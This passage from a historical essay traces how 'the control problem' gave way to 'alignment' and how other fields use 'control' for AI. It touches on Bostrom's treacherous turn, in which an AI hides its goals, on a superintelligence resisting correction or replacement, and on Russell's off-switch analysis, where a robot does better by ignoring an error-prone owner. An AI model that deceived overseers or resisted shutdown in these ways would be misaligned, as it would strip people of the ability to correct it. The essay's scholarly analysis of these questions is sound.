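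Bostrom also assumes that the control problem has to be solved before a superintelligence is built. He argues that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Engineers therefore couldn't stop if something went wrong, as they usually can when they test a new technology on a small scale, and he concludes that the number of failures of this kind will be "either zero or one". Wiener had warned about machines that people couldn't correct once they were running, and Bostrom thinks any unfriendly superintelligence would be one.

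These assumptions exclude many problems with automated systems. A biased lending program doesn't qualify because it has no decisive strategic advantage and its owners can correct it. A bored operator missing an alarm is a serious problem, but it doesn't qualify either. The definition also leaves out whether the principal deserves to be obeyed, which was Dai's first objection in 2013. Under this definition, a dictator who built a superintelligence that carried out his wishes perfectly would have solved the control problem.

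Bostrom was aware of this gap and gave it a separate name. His slides from January 2017 list "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" as two separate tasks (Bostrom, 2017). Because he is the best-known user of "control problem", this is some evidence against the common account that the term grew to cover AI governance.

### Does the problem justify delay?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar made one of the more direct challenges to Bostrom's book in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He used the definition of the control problem from the book's preface word for word and agreed that nobody had a solution, but denied that this was a reason to delay AI research.

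Agar distinguishes problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from problems that they can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build a battery that would last for 600, but designers knew roughly how to do it, mostly by continuing the work they were already doing. Nobody has a comparable idea of how to bring a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem, because he expects progress in AI itself to provide the solution.

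His main reason is that agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. Agar expects the first machines with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it. If a medical AI decides to give people cancer, it will probably reveal its plan by suddenly recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers can rewrite a machine's code, which gives them more control over it than parents have over a teenager. By the time AI systems become sophisticated, programmers will have spent years correcting them, and there will be many systems to restrain any that go wrong.

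*Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had already made a similar argument. He said that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and that if one did, they would change its algorithms.

Agar also accuses Bostrom of confusing the claim that a superintelligence with the goal of exterminating humanity would be hard to stop with the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. Agar says that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first. The distinction is useful, but the second claim is stronger than Bostrom needs. His pi-calculating machine, for example, has no goal of exterminating anyone. His argument needs the claim that the makers of the first superintelligence could easily fail to give it goals compatible with human survival. Bostrom thinks avoiding this failure will take a special effort, while Agar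 thinks ordinary engineering will be enough.

Agar doesn't discuss the treacherous turn, which is a serious difficulty for his argument. His evidence comes from clumsy machines, and Bostrom would agree that people can spot and fix their faults, but that evidence may not apply to machines that are no longer clumsy. Agar could reply that a machine that develops gradually may go through a stage when it wants to hide its goals but isn't yet good at it. Bostrom himself describes the point at which an AI first intends to deceive as a "vulnerable moment". Agar's optimism looks reasonable if that stage lasts for years and people are watching, but not if it lasts for days, as Bostrom thought possible in 2003.

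The battery comparison also leaves out the control problem's deadline. If a better battery arrives ten years late, drivers put up with shorter trips in the meantime, but a solution to the control problem that arrives after the first superintelligence may be of no use to anyone.

Whether slowing AI progress would help depends on what solving the control problem requires. Suppose superintelligence is 30 years away at the present pace, and researchers can't begin the last part of the problem until they can study machines that won't exist until year 20. If that part takes 15 years of thinking, however good the machines are, they finish in year 35, five years too late. At half the pace, the machines arrive in year 40 and superintelligence in year 60, so researchers finish in year 55, with five years to spare.

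Agar writes that any delay in AI "predictably delays the solution", which suggests a different case, where the last part of the work also needs steadily better machines. Halving the pace then moves the solution to year 70, still after superintelligence. He would be right that delay achieves nothing, but the solution would come too late at either speed. His conclusion holds only if the solution would come before superintelligence without any delay, and his only real argument that it will is the gradual growth of agency. If Dai was right that most of the problem is philosophy, a good part of the work doesn't depend on better machines, and extra time would be worth having.

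Agar may also have overstated how firmly Bostrom favoured delay. He writes that Bostrom "urges that we delay" human-level AI until someone solves the control problem. According to the seminar's reconstruction, the book contains arguments on both sides. The argument for slowing down is that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. The argument against is that society may not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way. If that effort started early, the supporting technologies would be less advanced, so it would take longer and leave more time to prepare. Bostrom thought it urgent to solve the control problem before superintelligence arrived, and slowing AI down was only one way to do that.

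Agar's last argument is that a small risk of extinction may be worth accepting for what AI can offer, just as it can be sensible to go for a jog even though jogging slightly raises your chance of a heart attack that morning. His main example of a benefit is a system that would search vast amounts of patient data for patterns in how cancers respond to treatment. But he also says that many of the benefits come from this kind of problem-solving AI, not from attempts to build conscious robots. If so, researchers could build the cancer system now and wait before building a general intelligence with goals of its own.

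## 2014 to 2021: alignment replaces control in research on advanced AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, called the problem "control", and by November "alignment" was in use as an alternative. Over the next four years, most of the people working on the problem switched to "alignment". They didn't all mean the same thing by it, and some meant something rather different from what Bostrom had meant by "control".

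### Where "alignment" came from

The phrase "value alignment" is older than Bostrom's book. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter used it in 2002 for the problem of getting a software agent to serve its user's aims. They treated the user and the software as principal and agent, much as Bostrom later treated a project and the machine it builds. Almost nobody adopted the phrase, and years later the paper had only 18 citations. Russell may have read it before he used the phrase himself, but there is no evidence either way.

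Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay for the website Edge. He worried that a machine's utility function, the score it tries to maximize, "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". This matters if the machine is good at making decisions, even if it has no malice or consciousness.

Part of his argument was mathematical, and a 2020 copy of Wikipedia's article on the control problem quotes it. If a system can set many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others, including ones that people care about, to extreme values.

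For example, a program might plan a van's trip past a cyclist. The trip takes 30 + 0.1g minutes, where g is the gap in metres, from 0 to 2, that the van leaves when it overtakes. If the program's only objective is to save time, it will pick g = 0. This saves twelve seconds compared with leaving a 2-metre gap, but removes the cyclist's whole safety margin, because the objective gives the gap no value.

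Russell thought people would have to solve the value alignment problem even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among them, so his term covered more machines than Bostrom's, which concerned superintelligence. Unlike Bostrom's, it excluded remedies that don't change a machine's values, such as locking the machine in a room.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, changed its vocabulary in the same few weeks. Its researchers still wrote "Friendly AI" in a draft of 23 October 2014, but by 20 November they were writing "aligned AI". In a research agenda online by early January, they called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

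Christiano credited the choice of the word "alignment" to Russell. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later recalled that MIRI had coordinated with Russell to introduce it. MIRI wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which made the research sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. The two accounts are compatible and both fit the dates, but the dates can't establish who influenced whom.

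In 2014, MIRI gave up the term "Friendly AI", not Bostrom's term "the control problem". "Alignment" replaced Bostrom's term later, mostly through people outside MIRI.

### From "AI control" to "AI alignment"

Christiano had been writing about "AI control problems" since at least 2013, and he named his blog "AI Control" after Bostrom's usage. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index page from February 2016, described the blog's subject as "the design of safe, efficient AI systems".

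That November, Christiano (2016) arranged three competing terms from broad to specific in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. AI safety covered everything to do with the risks of AI. AI control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and in particular keeping them from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Value alignment, the most specific, meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences.

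Alignment was therefore only a part of control in 2016. Less than two years later, Christiano was using "alignment" for roughly what he had called control. He had mostly changed the label rather than the subject, so counting keywords in his posts would give a misleading picture of his work. The blog's new name also obscures the change. At least one online bibliography now lists the 2016 post under the blog name "AI Alignment".

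The change came out of an email thread in 2017. Bensinger wrote to about a dozen people who often used these terms and suggested that they treat "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He argued that most people more or less did so already. He later clarified that he meant only what Bostrom called the second principal–agent problem, between a project and its machine. Christiano had been using "control problem" for that. He had no strong feelings about the word, several people had told him they disliked "control", and he went along with the others on the thread.

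This is unusually good evidence that "alignment" replaced "control", because a small group discussed the substitution and then made it, whereas the use of words usually changes without anyone deciding that it should. Bensinger's proposal kept Bostrom's ambiguity about whether the term covered the sponsor's problem with its own staff, until Bensinger clarified it.

In April 2018 Christiano published his own definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the intention was to buy what the person liked. Learning that the person prefers oranges would make the assistant better but not more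 aligned.

In a note on the history of the terms, he pointed out that "alignment" wasn't quite a synonym for "the control problem". The control problem was about coping with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment was one way of coping, by avoiding that difference. Putting the AI in a very secure box might help with the control problem but had nothing to do with alignment.

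After that the word spread quickly. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, started his *Alignment Newsletter* in the same month, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, took its name in July. OpenAI set up an alignment team and researchers at DeepMind published papers about "agent alignment". By October 2020, when Brian Christian published a popular book with the title *The Alignment Problem*, a general reader might well meet this word before Bostrom's. ("Safety" had remained in use as well, as in the widely cited 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".)

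### What people disliked about "control"

In *AI alignment*, a reference page first written for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that "control problem" can sound adversarial. He compares building an advanced AI to building a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction. "Control" suggests that the rocket already points the wrong way and people must wrestle with it.

The term "control" suggests restraint, so it made a Friendly AI, which would need none, sound like an exception, whereas "alignment" made building one sound like the whole job. The new word therefore favoured motivation selection and made capability control harder to mention.

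Yudkowsky also disliked "AI safety", because it suggests that people first build an advanced AI and then separately make it safe. He writes that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. The comparison has some merit, since a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. But engineers also post weight limits and send inspectors, and those measures are similar to what Bostrom meant by capability control.

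Bensinger also wanted a term that kept attention on engineering, so that people could work through the technical questions without pressure to argue about bad actors, rivalry between groups or ordinary moral philosophy. He thought those arguments could easily take over a conversation. "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" didn't suit him because people commonly used them to cover deliberate misuse as well.

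So at least one of the people who promoted "alignment" chose the term partly to keep social and political questions out, the opposite of what the common account implies.

### Three machines and three definitions

Yudkowsky's page doesn't clearly exclude those questions. It defines AI alignment as the "overarching research topic" of developing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. The topic even includes the debate over how fast an AI might become more capable. People usually attribute this broad meaning to MIRI.

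Suppose a laboratory has an AI that would kill its makers if it could. The AI runs on a computer with no network connection and answers chemistry questions by choosing from a list. It never escapes, and its answers lead to a useful drug.

Bostrom's control problem is solved here for as long as the confinement holds. He doubts that boxing would work, but he accepts it as a form of control if it does. The machine is not aligned by Christiano's definition. Under the broad definition, whether it is aligned depends on the results of running it, which so far are good. In later discussions, some researchers found it strange to call an AI aligned when it wanted to murder everyone and merely couldn't get away with it.

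If an AI does whatever its owner wants, and the owner wants to enslave a neighbouring country, Bostrom's control problem is solved if the owner is also the project's sponsor. If the owner is a programmer who stole the AI, only the second of Bostrom's two principal–agent problems is solved. The AI is also aligned by Christiano's definition, but it fails the broad definition badly. However, in 2018 Bensinger described alignment in a way that deliberately excluded conflicts among people, so on his reading the AI needn't be an alignment failure. People at MIRI could therefore disagree with MIRI's best-known definition.

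The remaining kind of AI means well but makes a mistake about values. Christiano discussed several examples. In one, an AI that understands consciousness no better than people do takes a risk under pressure from competitors. It runs simulations that turn out to contain a great deal of suffering, and its owners would be horrified to find out.

Christiano said he wouldn't call this an alignment problem, because people would face the question of which beings can suffer even if they didn't build an AI. He also expected the techniques for answering it to be unrelated to those for building an AI that doesn't kill everyone. By Bostrom's definition the project has failed, regardless of good intentions, because the machine acted against the project's interests. It has also failed by the broad definition.

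| Machine | Control problem (Bostrom) | Alignment (Christiano, 2018) | Alignment (MIRI's broad sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile but safely confined | Solved while the confinement holds | Not aligned | Depends on the results |
| Obeys a harmful owner | Solved if the owner is the sponsor | Aligned | Failure |
| Means well but errs about values | Failure if the error harms the project's interests | Aligned | Failure |

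"Alignment" replaced "control" as the name people gave their work, but the two concepts match only approximately. Bostrom accepted confining a machine in a box as a method of control, whereas Christiano's definition of alignment excludes it. Christiano's definition also counts a well-meaning machine as aligned even if it makes mistakes that Bostrom would count as failures, so it is not simply a smaller version of Bostrom's control problem. The broad sense of alignment goes further than Bostrom in holding the machine responsible for what its owner wants.

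### Which meaning came first

When LessWrong republished Christiano's definition of "AI alignment" later in 2018, Wei Dai objected that MIRI had already been using the term in a broader sense. He thought the earlier meaning should have priority.

Part of his concern was that the term could mislead readers. If someone wrote that they were cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, a reader who knew MIRI's definition might think the writer was optimistic about the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well.

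Dai also thought the narrow definition left out urgent problems. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement couldn't keep up, or it might produce wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments. Under Christiano's definition these were failures of competence, so Dai feared that researchers would treat them as less important. Christiano partly agreed. He had written that the problems he left out were much less urgent, and he now said he shouldn't have used a definition to imply priorities.

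Christiano did not accept Dai's history. He thought MIRI's early phrase about reliably pursuing beneficial goals meant basically the same as his own definition, since doing what the user wants is one beneficial goal. Dai replied that people can be wrong about their own values. If someone asks for something harmful, a machine that obeys might be aligned in Christiano's sense without pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano then explained that by "want" he meant an idealised version of what a person wants, not whatever they ask for. This brings the two definitions much closer, though a reader who took "want" in its everyday sense would not have known that he meant this.

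Dai was probably right about what MIRI intended. Earlier versions of Yudkowsky's page described an equally broad subject under the name "value alignment theory". Bensinger also recalled that "Friendly AI research" had always meant the full technical problem, and that "alignment" had replaced that term. But Christiano had a good case about how people used the word. Nearly all the problems MIRI discussed as "alignment" fitted his definition, and someone from MIRI had offered him the word in a narrow sense. Neither could settle the matter by date, because Dai couldn't find out when the Arbital pages were written.

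Shah had suggested splitting the overall task into motivation and competence, so Dai proposed calling the narrow problem "AI motivation" and keeping "alignment" for the broad one. Christiano thought "motivation" would sound to people like treating machines as human, and he pointed out that most existing uses of "alignment" would have to change. He suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad problem instead, which Dai was willing to accept if everyone could agree to use it.

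Everyone did not. Bensinger eventually gave up on a uniform meaning and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference mattered.

In a later exchange, Christiano objected more strongly to the outcome definition. He argued that almost everyone who works on AI thinks their work helps it have good outcomes. By that definition, AI ethics is alignment research if it helps, and so is work that simply makes AI more capable. He thought that people who used "alignment" this way couldn't complain if the word came to mean "anything at all".

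He described much the same change as the common account, in which a technical term grows into a catch-all. But the term he described was "alignment", and one of its definitions was broad from early on.

### Wikipedia changes the name

Wikipedia is useful here because its editors argue in public and their comments are dated. Other sites have copied the "AI control problem" article at various times, preserving old versions.

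HandWiki's older copy probably dates from early 2018, since its latest references are from January of that year. Its opening describes the control problem as a "hypothetical puzzle" about a superintelligent agent and lists two strategies, capability control and "motivational control".

By November 2020, the blog copy uses "issue" instead of "hypothetical puzzle", but still describes the machine as a superintelligent agent. It keeps Bostrom's heading but replaces "motivational control", the term for one of his two classes of method, with "alignment", as an editor had suggested in April 2020.

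HandWiki's later copy, which cites pages accessed on 7 February 2021, defines the control problem as how to build "AI systems" that will aid their creators. Superintelligence now appears in the next sentence, described as "one particular concern".

This is a real broadening of "control problem", and it even passes the stricter test that people who knew the narrow meaning must have developed the wider one from it. Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, the page where editors discuss the article, records that it was deliberate. The same list of plans from April 2020 included reducing the emphasis on superintelligence and extending the article to "AGI or just AI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.)

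The broadening was limited, though. It added weaker machines to the subject, but not privacy, accountability or corporate power. The 2020 version had already mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language, and a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. It gave them as examples of unintended behaviour that research on the control problem might help to prevent.

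An editor with the username SoerenMind, who had worked in four AI safety labs, mainly made the case for renaming the article. In August 2020 SoerenMind wrote that researchers typically no longer counted alignment as part of AI control and instead saw the two as complementary, because people could align an AI without controlling it, or the reverse. The term "control problem" survived in some popular writing. Another editor, Rolf H Nelson, replied that good sources supported conflicting terminologies, so the editors would have to use their own judgement.

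SoerenMind rewrote the sections on alignment and capability control before the article was renamed, and announced on 7 February 2021 that the new text was in place. In January 2021 the editor was still planning to propose a new name, perhaps "AI Safety" or "AI Alignment & Control", and by 1 June 2022 the article was called "AI alignment". SoerenMind approved of the change because it reduced the overlap with related articles and gave the page a "specific and clearly defined issue".

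Three days later Nelson suggested moving the material on capability control to a separate article. Wikipedia now has separate pages for alignment and capability control, and neither is titled "the control problem", Bostrom's term for the whole subject.

The Wikipedia article's new title is evidence of what alignment researchers called their work, but only weak evidence of what anybody else called it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, one of the people who rewrote the article names several fellow contributors, including two from the Center for AI Safety, and thanks the forum's readers for extensive feedback. The article had about 20,000 readers in a month, so alignment researchers were writing a large part of the public description of their own field. They followed Wikipedia's procedures and announced what they were doing.

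### Those who kept "control"

Russell had helped to start the move to "alignment", yet he gave his 2019 book *Human Compatible* the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He later used the subtitle as the title of an essay, in which he writes of "Turing's problem of control", a name that Turing never used.

The book criticises what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Control engineers do the same when they minimise a cost function. Russell thinks this can't keep working outside the laboratory, because people can rarely write down everything they care about. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) used the vocabulary of alignment to summarise his view that a fixed reward function will inevitably lead to "misaligned AI".

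Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

To see why, let U be the value of a robot's plan to its owner. Only the owner knows U. The robot can carry out the plan, which is worth E[U], the expected value of U given the robot's information. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the owner to decide. An owner who never makes mistakes will allow the plan if U is above zero and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0.

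In an invented example, the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because the owner will stop the plan if it is bad.

Waiting is still worth 4.4 if the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. But if they are wrong half the time, it is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better by ignoring them.

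Russell describes the robot's incentive to let people switch it off as "non-negative", which means it can be zero. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks its owner sometimes errs, it will prefer not to ask. This does no harm when the robot is right, but it is dangerous when the robot is wrong, perhaps because its designers gave it a list of possible preferences that left out the true one. Russell argues that the machine must give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. That protects against certainty in principle but would be hard to achieve in an actual program.

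Russell also lists as an open problem how a machine that serves several people should act when their preferences conflict, or when some of them want others to suffer. Bostrom's definition had avoided this question.

All of this counts as motivation selection in Bostrom's scheme. A machine that followed Russell's principles would be aligned by Christiano's definition, or at least trying to be. Russell therefore still used the word "control" for a research programme that most of his colleagues would have called alignment. His essay also describes social media algorithms that learn to make users more predictable. He later gave the same example to the Senate, where it fit his definition poorly. It fits the essay because the problem with the standard model is a badly chosen objective, which weak machines can have too.

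Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, kept the word "control" for a different reason. In 2020 he asked how humanity could remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. His version of the problem is about control by humanity, not only by the AI's makers, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not have solved it.

Yampolskiy (2022) doubted that anyone could solve the control problem, and collected arguments from several disciplines that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". The claim depends heavily on what "fully" means, and he illustrated the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Another car might wait for a safe place to pull over. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives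 to the next rest stop. A car with still more discretion takes the passenger to the gym without being told to, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

The passenger loses some control at each step and, until the gym, is probably better off for it. Yampolskiy argues that safety and control can conflict, because a machine that takes every order literally is dangerous, while one that always acts on its own judgment of what is best leaves nobody else in charge. Christiano's definition doesn't raise this difficulty directly, since it concerns what the machine is trying to do and not who makes the decisions. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post written after the release of ChatGPT, makes a similar complaint about the newer term, "alignment". It describes the goal of AI safety as ensuring that "humanity has control over its future", and expresses doubt that matching a machine to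 any particular intent would be enough.

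## 2013 to 2025: other fields use the phrase for other problems

While alignment researchers were giving up the word "control", other writers were applying it to AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. They worried about drivers who stop watching the road, weapons that pick their own targets, and officials who approve whatever a computer recommends. Their citations suggest that most of them did not take the word from Bostrom and stretch its meaning, which is evidence against the common account.

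### The operator who stops watching

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) uses "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise reliable machines to grow complacent, rely too heavily on the machine, or doubt their own judgement when it conflicts with the machine's output.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), she argued that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the person with the rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job. The person also gets worse at handling them, because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge also cited evidence that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people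 can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, no person can check its decisions in real time. The supervisor can only ask whether each decision looks acceptable, and she called that job "an impossible task".

Zerilli and colleagues focus on the supervisor's attitude to the machine, which Bainbridge mentioned only briefly. Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency is a failure to check, as when a ship's officer never looks out of the window. Automation bias is trusting the machine over other evidence, including one's own senses, as when the officer sees a lighthouse on the wrong side but still believes the chart display.

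The obvious remedies don't work very well. Experts are as prone to complacency as novices. Briefing people about automation bias doesn't seem to weaken it, and a second supervisor may only allow both to relax. An experiment from 2000 found less bias among people who had to answer for their results, but later reviewers thought the evidence inconclusive. Zerilli and colleagues have some hope for "catch trials", in which managers plant errors to keep supervisors alert. If these work, it is because they secretly make a reliable system less reliable. (A footnote mentions a drawback, which is that staff may start to assume that odd-looking cases aren't real.)

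They conclude that people can't literally solve this control problem but can often avoid it. Their main rule is that, outside some special circumstances, people should use an automated tool for a high-stakes decision only if it makes that decision significantly better than people do.

For example, suppose a caseworker working alone gets 3 decisions in 100 wrong, and a tool gets 4 wrong. A manager might buy the tool anyway, expecting a caseworker who checks it to catch three of its four errors. If the caseworker becomes complacent and catches only one, three errors remain, the same number as without the tool. If the caseworker catches none, the decisions are worse than before. But a tool that gets 1 decision in 200 wrong is an improvement even if nobody checks its decisions.

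They also recommend dividing a decision so that the machine handles only the parts it does very well, which leaves the person with real work to do. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for injuries regardless of fault. It handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning software, built on data from 12 million past claims, that would accept simple claims immediately and send the rest to staff. The software could not decline a claim, so no injured person would lose a payment because a bored official agreed with a machine. (Staff might still take a referral as a hint that something was wrong with the claim.)

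The rule is weak because Zerilli and colleagues write as if "better than human" and "near perfect" were the same standard. They list both automatic gearboxes and software that predicts court rulings as systems that pose no control problem. One such program predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. But it was still wrong a quarter of the time, and an alert lawyer might have caught some of those errors, so complacency about such a tool is still a problem.

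Zerilli and colleagues introduce the name as their own, with the words "what we shall term". They cite a lot of research on pilots, drivers and ships' crews, but nothing by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Russell. (The Wiener they cite is the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, not Norbert Wiener.) This is good but not conclusive evidence that they coined the phrase independently. They may well have heard it before, because they discussed the work at a roundtable in Oxford in 2017, and Bostrom, who worked there, had published a bestseller about "the control problem" three years earlier. But they took their meaning of the phrase from Bainbridge.

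This usage spread a little. In June 2022 Katie Goodger summarised the paper for the professional network Knowledge Hub and wrote that operators' complacency "is referred to as the control problem", as if this were the standard name.

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, begins with the usual control problem, citing Bostrom and Russell, and observes that they write as though more control were always better. Some kinds of control, such as control over other people, are ethically doubtful, so Nyholm asks when it is clearly good to keep complete control over robots, especially humanoid ones. He calls this the "new" control problem, adding it to Bostrom's without redefining the original.

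### The commander and the weapon

In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. A few months earlier, the US Defense Department had told its weapon designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and "meaningful human control" became the best-known term for what many of them wanted to keep.

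The word "meaningful" matters because a person can easily be in the loop but have control in name only. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the example of someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates that they should, without really understanding what is happening.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who use the weapon must make informed, conscious decisions about using it. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The military must also have tested the weapon and trained its operators, so that they can control it in practice.

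Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles an area and dives at any radar that matches one on a list. If it searches an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes, the commander can predict fairly well what it might hit and weigh the military gain against the likely harm to civilians, as the law of war requires. If it searches a busy port for three days, a ferry with a similar radar may arrive on Wednesday, and nobody who approved the launch on Monday will have considered whether to attack it. So the commander needs to limit where the drone goes, how long it searches and what it may attack, but doesn't have to steer it every second.

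The main disagreement is about how much control is enough. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that soldiers have long used weapons that they can't call back after firing, often with poor information about where they will land. A standard that condemned all of those weapons would apply to war in general, not specifically to autonomous weapons. Campaigners can reply that a crew that misjudges a target is still different from a crew that never chose one. The phrase was easier to support because Article 36 left the exact threshold for governments to negotiate, but this also made it harder to apply.

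Article 36 published its call more than a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took its requirements from the law of war, so none of this came from him. Much the same objection applies to weapons with no intelligence, such as a landmine triggered by its victim's weight. The campaigners used "control" in its ordinary sense and gave the technical meaning to "meaningful". They didn't call their subject "the control problem".

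In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate and extended it to autonomous systems in general, including self-driving cars. On their account, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. Zerilli and colleagues cite them and use the phrase for decision software that behaves as its operators wish and that the operators can correct or stop in time.

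### Control as one principle among several

By the late 2010s, governments, companies and campaign groups were publishing lists of principles for AI. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 of these documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found eight common themes. One was "human control of technology", which appeared in 69% of the documents and tied with the promotion of human values as the least common theme. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency in 94%, and safety and security in 81%.

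In these documents, "control" became one item on a responsible AI list, and a fairly small one beside privacy and fairness. This is almost the reverse of the common account, in which "control" grew to include them.

Most of what Fjeld and colleagues put under this theme concerned automated decisions about individuals. For example, a bank customer should be able to opt out of automated loan decisions, or ask for a person to review a refusal. Other documents called for human control only in general terms.

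The right to a human review has a legal history much older than Bostrom's book. A French law of 1978 forbade officials to judge people's behaviour by automated profiling alone. A 1995 directive extended a similar protection across the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, replaced the directive in May 2018. The legislators were worried about citizens facing officials who no longer listened to them, rather than about machines that might resist their makers.

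One of the 36 documents, the Asilomar AI Principles, is more closely connected to Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, drew up the principles around a January 2017 conference that he attended. Under "ethics and values", the "human control" principle is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The principles on superintelligence and self-improving machines are under a separate heading, "longer-term issues". So even people who knew Bostrom's problem well treated it separately from human control, which they grouped with privacy and fairness.

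Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, groups these problems together. He collects dozens of published definitions of the AI control problem "and related terms", among which he includes AI governance and ethical AI. The collection contains Bostrom's definition, the Asilomar principle about delegating decisions, and Google's promise that its technologies will be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". Under the heading "types of control problems", he also lists fairness, accountability and transparency among the safety issues of present-day AI.

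This is the sort of evidence that would support the common account, since Yampolskiy had read Bostrom and extended the category himself. But within a few pages he drops the broad meaning by setting aside the easier types and defining the problem in terms of "a superior form of intelligence".

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), an essay on a personal website, also uses the phrase broadly. It begins with Wiener's warning about machines that do what people ask for and not what they want, then turns to critics who ask who designed a technology and who benefits from it. One of its cases is a teenager whose hand-me-down laptop lets an intruder record her, because she can't afford security software and has no time to learn to use the free kind. The essay treats this case, in which no machine outwits its designer, as part of a wider question about human control of technology.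 But it also contrasts the versions of the problem and warns that they may appeal to "perhaps incompatible audiences".

The European Union turned one of these principles into law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission had put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The AI Act of 2024 repeats the seven in its preamble and deals with oversight in Article 14. (The Act's rules for general-purpose models are a separate matter.)

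Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff or that authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

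The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, though it resembles a precaution against the superintelligent machine Bostrom described. For example, an employer might need the button if a hiring program started rejecting everyone over fifty.

The clearest borrowing in Article 14 comes from research on operators by Bainbridge's successors. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the text calls "automation bias". The concept entered European law this way, though not under the name "control problem". However, awareness is one of the remedies that Zerilli and colleagues thought least likely to help.

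### Whether oversight rules make things worse

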